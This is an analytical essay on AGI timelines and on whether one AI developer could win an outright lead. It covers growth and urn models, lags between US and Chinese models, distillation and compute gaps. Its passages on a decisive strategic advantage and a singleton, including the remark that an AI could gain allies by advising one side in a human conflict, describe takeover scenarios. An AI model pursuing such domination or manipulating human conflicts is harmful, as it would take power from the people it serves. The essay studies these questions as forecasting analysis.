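Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expects the full automation of remote work, meaning any job a person can do from home, to take about 20 years. He estimates that such work pays around $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asks when AI revenue will reach that amount. Extrapolating the growth of Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, gives seven or eight years, but revenue growth usually slows as an industry grows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, about ten times in all, and has doubled at most twice since 2000 after inflation. In Erdil's preferred forecast, growth slows by about 30% with each doubling.

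He also thinks AI will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. AI needs surprisingly little computing power for arithmetic or translation, but its advantage over brains shrinks on the tasks they evolved to do well. In 2024, the world's Nvidia chips had less than a thousandth of the computing power of all human brains combined. In 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year might buy ten times as much computing power as all those brains have. He thinks there is only about a 10% chance that software progress will speed up tenfold without many more chips, because he expects research to run short of experiments and real-world data.

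The first argument depends mostly on its rule about revenue. If AI revenue starts at $150 billion and triples every year, it reaches $20 trillion in the first half of 2031. If growth slows by 30% with each doubling, so that each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the last, reaching $20 trillion takes about 17 years. Erdil's date therefore barely changes, despite the extraordinary growth since he wrote.

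But the growth does count against the rule. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has doubled more than four times since the start of 2025. Under the rule, its growth should have slowed to about a fifth of its initial rate over that period, but it hasn't slowed at all. This weakens Erdil's forecast but doesn't refute it, because he was forecasting a whole industry over eight years, and the internet companies also looked unstoppable until 2000. The argument about brains doesn't depend on revenue growth, but it assumes that AI will be no more efficient than a brain when it first does all remote work, and Erdil admits nobody knows that.

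Erdil gives about a 30% chance of full automation within 10 years and 50% within 20. That averages about 3 percentage points a year in the first decade and 2 in the second, so even this forecast has no gap in the middle.

### If 2030 passes without AGI

Three observations by 2030 would count against the argument:

- The leading companies' training compute is still growing threefold a year or more, and there is no AGI. The slowdown would then be later than the argument says, and the fast period would extend into the 2030s.
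- Compute growth falls below twofold for two or three years, but AI's abilities keep improving at the old pace. The yearly chance would then have no reason to drop.
- AI earns a trillion dollars or more a year while people still do most remote work. That would pay for further growth from a middling level of ability.

If compute slowed in 2027 instead, the argument would survive, but its early peak would be smaller.

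Suppose growth slows on schedule and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030. In the calculation with 5-fold growth until then, 2.8 of the ten tenfold rises have passed without AGI. The remaining 7.2 share all the probability, so the chance for each goes up from 10% to 13.9%, and the chance for 2031 goes up from 1.5% to 2.0%. The median still moves later, from 2046 to 2055. A forecaster who at the start of 2027 gave AGI a 37% chance of arriving within ten years should, at the start of 2031, give it a 20% chance of arriving within the next ten.

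Someone torn between two theories should also update how likely each theory is to be right. If the theories start out equally credible, and one gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 while the other gives it 5%, then the first theory's probability falls from 50% to 17% if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

How much compute developers have tried matters more than how many years have passed. Four years of 5-fold annual growth in compute test 2.8 orders of magnitude, but four years of 1.5-fold annual growth test only 0.7. If a war over Taiwan or a financial crash held compute back until 2030, the absence of AGI by then would be little evidence about how much compute it needs, and the period of fast growth might still lie ahead.

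## Races that one developer is said to win outright

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive treat AI developers as a group. Another either-or argument is that one developer will get so far ahead of the others that none can catch it, or else no lead will last.

The usual terms for the one-winner outcome come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarises the relevant chapter. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A project with such a lead could form a "singleton", a single agency able to solve every major global coordination problem.

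The argument has four premises:

1. A lead compounds, because better AI does better research on its successor.
2. Rivals can't copy the leader's discoveries fast enough to make up for this.
3. Rivals can't respond in any other way before the lead becomes overwhelming.
4. The leader can convert better AI into market or political power.

In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He argued that if takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may be far weaker on the day the leader reaches superintelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also predicts that self-improvement will widen the gap to a rival a few months behind, which makes a single winner more likely. Kokotajlo (2019) gave a single AI project at least a 30% chance of a decisive advantage even if AI develops like the Industrial Revolution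 but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw.

### Christiano, Hanson and Hoffman

Christiano replied to Bostrom in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling an invention than by keeping it to itself, and because the rest of the world does far more research than any one group. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Budgets have grown since then, and at Anthropic's spending of close to $40 billion a year, the same calculation gives a 250-fold rise, which is still enormous.

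Hanson doubted that one discovery could put a project far ahead. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen a system's overall design make a huge difference compared with other reasonable designs. The transformer has since made such a difference, but Google published it in 2017 and its rivals adopted it, so even a discovery of that size didn't produce a single winner.

Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds two conditions for one developer to win outright. Self-improvement must be the fastest way for an AI to progress, and leading projects must keep their methods secret. If an AI can progress faster by trading with others, its growth depends on theirs. In the paper's simplest model, software and purchased hardware matter equally, and the AI does best if it spends half its effort earning money to buy hardware.

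### Two developers, one 10% ahead

Suppose two developers' AI systems follow the growth equation with the same constant k, and the leader starts 10% ahead. The table shows the leader's level divided by the follower's. The exponent of 1.39 comes from the central values that Li and colleagues used.

| Follower's improvement so far | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.39 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
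| 10-fold | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 11 |
| 11-fold | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.28 | Infinite |
| 100-fold | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.89 | – |
| 1,000-fold | 1.003 | 1.10 | 7.3 | – |

When p is 1, both systems grow by the same percentage, so the ratio stays at 1.1. When p is 0.5, the square root of A rises at a steady rate. The leader's square root stays 0.05 ahead of the follower's, so the ratio falls toward 1 as both grow. When p is 2, 1/A falls at a steady rate, starting at 0.91 for the leader and 1 for the follower. The leader reaches its singularity when its 1/A reaches zero. The follower's 1/A is still 0.09 at that point, so the follower has improved only 11-fold.

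That last result depends heavily on p being as high as 2, which in the standard model with λ at 1 means that ideas never get harder to find. By the time the leader reaches its singularity, the follower has improved about 4,900-fold if p is 1.39, and more than 10<sup>20</sup>-fold if p is 1.1. A small lead therefore stays small for a very long time when returns are only slightly above the threshold.

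The follower stays the same amount of time behind the leader throughout. If the follower starts by improving at 100% a year, it reaches the leader's starting level in about five weeks. From then on it repeats the leader's path five weeks later, whatever p is. If p is 2, the leader reaches its singularity after about 11 months and the follower after 12.

The lead can be enormous but brief. Real software can improve only up to a ceiling, which the follower would reach five weeks after the leader. The ratio between them would rise steeply and then fall back to 1. To win outright, the leader would have to use those five weeks to stop the follower or to take control of something the follower couldn't take back. If each round of improvement took some minimum time, the lead would be smaller still, because few rounds fit into five weeks.

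### A lead in months and a lead in capability

If a follower stays a fixed number of months behind the leader, the gap in capability widens whenever progress accelerates. The next table shows how much better the leader's software is at several lags, if software now improves threefold a year.

| Lag | At the present pace | At 3 times the pace | At 10 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 3 times | 39 times |
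| 7 months | 1.9 times | 6.8 times | About 600 times |
| 14 months | 3.6 times | 47 times | About 370,000 times |

When progress speeds up, the gap in capability stays the same only if the lag shrinks by the same factor. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a rival seven months behind must cut its lag to three weeks.

A forecaster therefore needs to compare a rival's lag with the length of the takeoff. In 41% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, three years of AI progress happened in four months. A rival four months behind could then be behind by as much progress as used to take three years.

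Assuming equal constants also overstates the follower's progress if it has fewer chips. In the standard model, k is proportional to C<sup>λ</sup>, so with λ at 0.3 a developer with a tenth of the chips progresses half as fast. If p is 1 and the two developers grow at continuous rates of 100% and 50% a year, the ratio between them rises from 1.1 to 4.9 in three years. A lasting difference in chips can therefore matter much more than a 10% head start, even without a threshold.

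### How copying limits the gap

Copying helps a follower more the further behind it is, because there is more for it to copy. Suppose the leader improves by 10% a month through its own research and the follower by 5%, and copying closes a fifth of the gap each month. At first the gap is small, so copying adds little and the gap widens. Once the gap reaches roughly 25%, closing a fifth of it adds about 5% a month, which offsets the leader's faster research and stops the gap from growing.

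If the leader's secrecy halves the rate of copying, the gap settles at about twice the size. The gap keeps growing only if the leader's monthly advantage also keeps growing and copying doesn't speed up with it. The advantage could keep growing if returns stay above the threshold. But copying could also speed up, since automated researchers can read a rival's papers and test its model faster than people can.

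In this model, the final gap varies smoothly with the leader's advantage and the rate of copying, so it could be 5%, 50% or fivefold. An outcome between one winner and small leads doesn't require either factor to have an exact value.

### Urns and increasing returns

Mathematicians have found a similar threshold in a process with two urns, or bins. Each new ball goes into one of the bins, with a probability proportional to the number of balls already there raised to the power p. Oliveira and Spencer (2018), in *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, bring together the main results:

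- If p is above 1, one bin eventually gets every new ball. Khanin and Khanin proved this for a model of how neurons grow.
- If p is exactly 1, the shares settle at proportions that depend on chance and the starting numbers.
- If p is below 1, the shares even out at half each, as Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher proved.

If p is above 1/2, one bin eventually takes the lead for good, even when the shares are evening out. If p is below 1/2, the lead keeps changing forever.

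The standard proof treats the urn as a race between bins. Each bin collects balls independently, and a bin holding n balls waits an average of 1/n<sup>p</sup> for the next one. If p is above 1, the waits add up to a finite time, so each bin would receive infinitely many balls by some random date. The bin that does so first gets every ball from some point on. This is the race between the two developers with chance added, and the requirement that the waits have a finite sum is a version of Ord's integral for quantities that grow one step at a time.

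Chance can overturn a small lead when there are few balls. With p at 2, a bin that starts with 10 balls against 11 still wins about a third of the time. Its chance falls to about 12% at 100 against 110, and to about one in ten thousand at 1,000 against 1,100. According to *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, when there are very many balls, a bin with 52% of them will almost certainly never fall back to 51%. Competition between AI developers is probably closer to the case with few balls, because each company releases only a few major models a year and any of them may disappoint. The winner would then remain uncertain for some time, even with strong feedback.

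*Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) lets the number of new balls change over time, as the number of new customers does in a growing market. It distinguishes monopoly, where the loser gets no more balls, from dominance, where the loser's share becomes negligible. Under dominance, a losing developer could gain customers every year and still end up with almost none of the market.

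The economist W. Brian Arthur applied this kind of reasoning to markets in the 1980s. In his 1989 model of two competing technologies, two types of customer arrive in random order. Each type prefers a different technology, but everyone values a technology more if many people already use it. Sooner or later a run of customers of the same type puts one technology so far ahead that even customers who prefer the other one choose it. The market is then locked in, possibly to the worse technology.

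Lock-in happens only if users gain more from choosing the more popular of two technologies than from choosing the one they would otherwise prefer. If the benefit of popularity levels off too early, both technologies survive. For AI models, that benefit may be too weak to stop customers from switching to save money. *Axios' AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a software executive who says that use of open-weight models, which anyone can download, has surged because the leading models are too expensive. Another executive says that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price.

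### How far behind the followers are

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months when Epoch AI measured the gap in October 2025, and by an average of four months from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI, 2026).

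The measured gap between two developers' models depends strongly on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) fixed its list of tests in advance, included some that were not public, and found a lag of about eight months. V4 Pro almost matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, but on a private software engineering test it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times V4 Pro's.

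*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. But a gap in test scores can shrink simply because the leader is close to full marks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examines Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index that favours everyday agent and coding work, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of its Epoch Capabilities Index score.

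Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios presented the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink. Several government tests focus on cyberattacks. K3 had matched the leaders on other benchmarks, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

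The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), found that open-weight models' lag in cyber ability had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of an OpenAI model released six months earlier. *Epoch AI's Open-weight models* lists a later cyber estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

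| Model and ability | Date of the model or test | Lag in months | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | April 2026 | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, cyber | June 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Kimi K3, overall | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

These tests differ too much to show a trend, but none suggests that the followers have caught up or dropped out of the race.

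These figures all measure the backward lag, which is the time since the frontier was at the follower's present level. The forward lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if both developers follow the same path, and the forward lag is longer if the follower is slower. In July, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot and Z.ai would each match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after its announcement. That is much longer than K3's backward lag, though the forecast assumes that recent trends will continue.

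### Distillation and the compute gap

The followers stay close with much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In the standard model with r at 1, two developers whose research inputs always differ tenfold end up tenfold apart in software. The measured gap between open and closed models is about 8 index points. Cunningham and colleagues count each point as 15% more effective compute, which makes the gap only about threefold, and that includes differences in training chips as well as software. So copying, in some form, has probably made up for much of the difference.

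Some of the copying is ordinary imitation. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But rich companies can also learn from the open models of poorer ones.

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, since the leader has already paid to develop the stronger model. Epoch AI estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a smaller one with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 73% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 80%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. About 4 billion tokens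 of text can be enough for such training, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

Distillation alone can't put a follower ahead, and it stops working if the leader withholds its best models. Followers also need their own computing power for the trial-and-error training behind strong reasoning. If the gap in chips widens, followers have a larger disadvantage to make up through distillation.

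The largest data centres suggest that the gap between American and Chinese computing capacity will widen. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to *Epoch AI's AI data centers*. *Epoch AI's Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has the equivalent of about 1.7 million. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, Horinger will have only about 3% of the largest data centre's capacity by early 2028.

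One site is a poor measure of a country's supply, but chip production shows a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. These figures imply that its lead in total computing power produced shrinks only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. Chinese developers can rent or smuggle foreign chips, so their disadvantage is much smaller than Huawei's. Still, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

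### Changes of leader and shares of the market

If a lead compounds, the leader should become harder to overtake. In Epoch AI's index, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice between August 2025 and March 2026. Most of these changes were smaller than the margin of error, so they show that the companies were close but not which one was ahead. Several companies have also had the largest data centre at some point since 2024.

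The leading Chinese developer has also changed. CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro had passed it by April 2026, and the newest leading models have come from Z.ai and Moonshot. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

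The research firm SemiAnalysis sees a cycle in this record. At the start of each era (early scaling, reasoning and agents), one company makes an advance and jumps ahead, and then others work out how it did so and catch up. That fits a race in which rivals copy the leader better than one in which the leader keeps pulling away. But all three eras began while people did most of the research, so the pattern may not hold once AI does most of it.

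Market shares are harder to compare. Several Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. Epoch AI warns that this is misleading because most Claude users, for instance, probably don't go through OpenRouter.

Revenue is far more concentrated. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, while OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $30 billion a year by the start of 2026. Revenue can evidently differ several hundredfold between developers whose AI is only months apart. Some of that difference comes from Z.ai's lower prices and limited access to Western customers, so it doesn't measure what customers would pay for slightly better AI.

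The market has two large sellers at the top, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had much less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025 but was earning more by late 2026, so OpenAI's advantage in chips did not keep it ahead in revenue.

### From better AI to power

Even a very large lead in capability may not give one organisation control. Grace points out that AI systems could together be far more capable than all of humanity, with copies of them working for many different owners. A developer that sells its AI widely helps bring this about. Bostrom expected governments to monitor the leading projects or take them over if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. Christiano thinks a state is more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let the company seize everyone else's.

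In the discussion of Grace's post, one reader suggested the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas as examples of a decisive advantage, since a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies were major reasons the Spanish won. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also find allies by advising one side in a human conflict. The conquests show that a small group can win without matching its opponents' resources, but not that better technology is enough.

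The atomic bomb is a useful comparison because one country had a clear lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The same reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. The four-year monopoly did not produce a singleton, partly because the United States chose not to try for one.

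A rival state that can't catch up could still attack the leader's data centres, steal its models or cut off its supply of chips. It would only need to do so before the leader gained overwhelming power, which might take years or only weeks.

### Signs of a runaway leader

The clearest support for the argument would be rivals falling further behind the leaders as AI takes over research. The most useful comparison is between American companies with similar access to chips, because export controls could make Chinese models fall further behind even if automated research gave the leaders no compounding advantage.

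A constant lag would also support the argument if progress were accelerating, because the same number of months would then represent a larger gap in capability. If the whole frontier had sped up as much as METR estimates Anthropic did, nearly twofold, followers would have had to roughly halve their lag to keep the capability gap constant. Instead, the lag of open-weight models grew from three months to four, and the gap grew from 7 index points to 8. This is only weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the changes are small and AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities had shrunk.

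Another sign would be leaders keeping their best models for their own research. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. The company announced the model in April for a limited programme, and launched the similarly capable Fable 5 in June. Outsiders waited about three and a half months for comparable ability, a delay that comparisons of public releases don't count. scaling01 attributes such delays mainly to legal uncertainty about models with dangerous abilities. Withholding models would support the argument more strongly if companies did it to protect their lead, and if the lead then grew.

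Several observations would count against the argument:

- The lag in months falls at least as fast as progress speeds up, so the gap in capability stops growing.
- A developer whose AI does most of its research loses the lead to one that has automated less.
- Followers keep pace with models whose outputs they have never been able to use for training.
- One developer gets far ahead in capability for a year or more, but its share of revenue and its influence over governments barely change.
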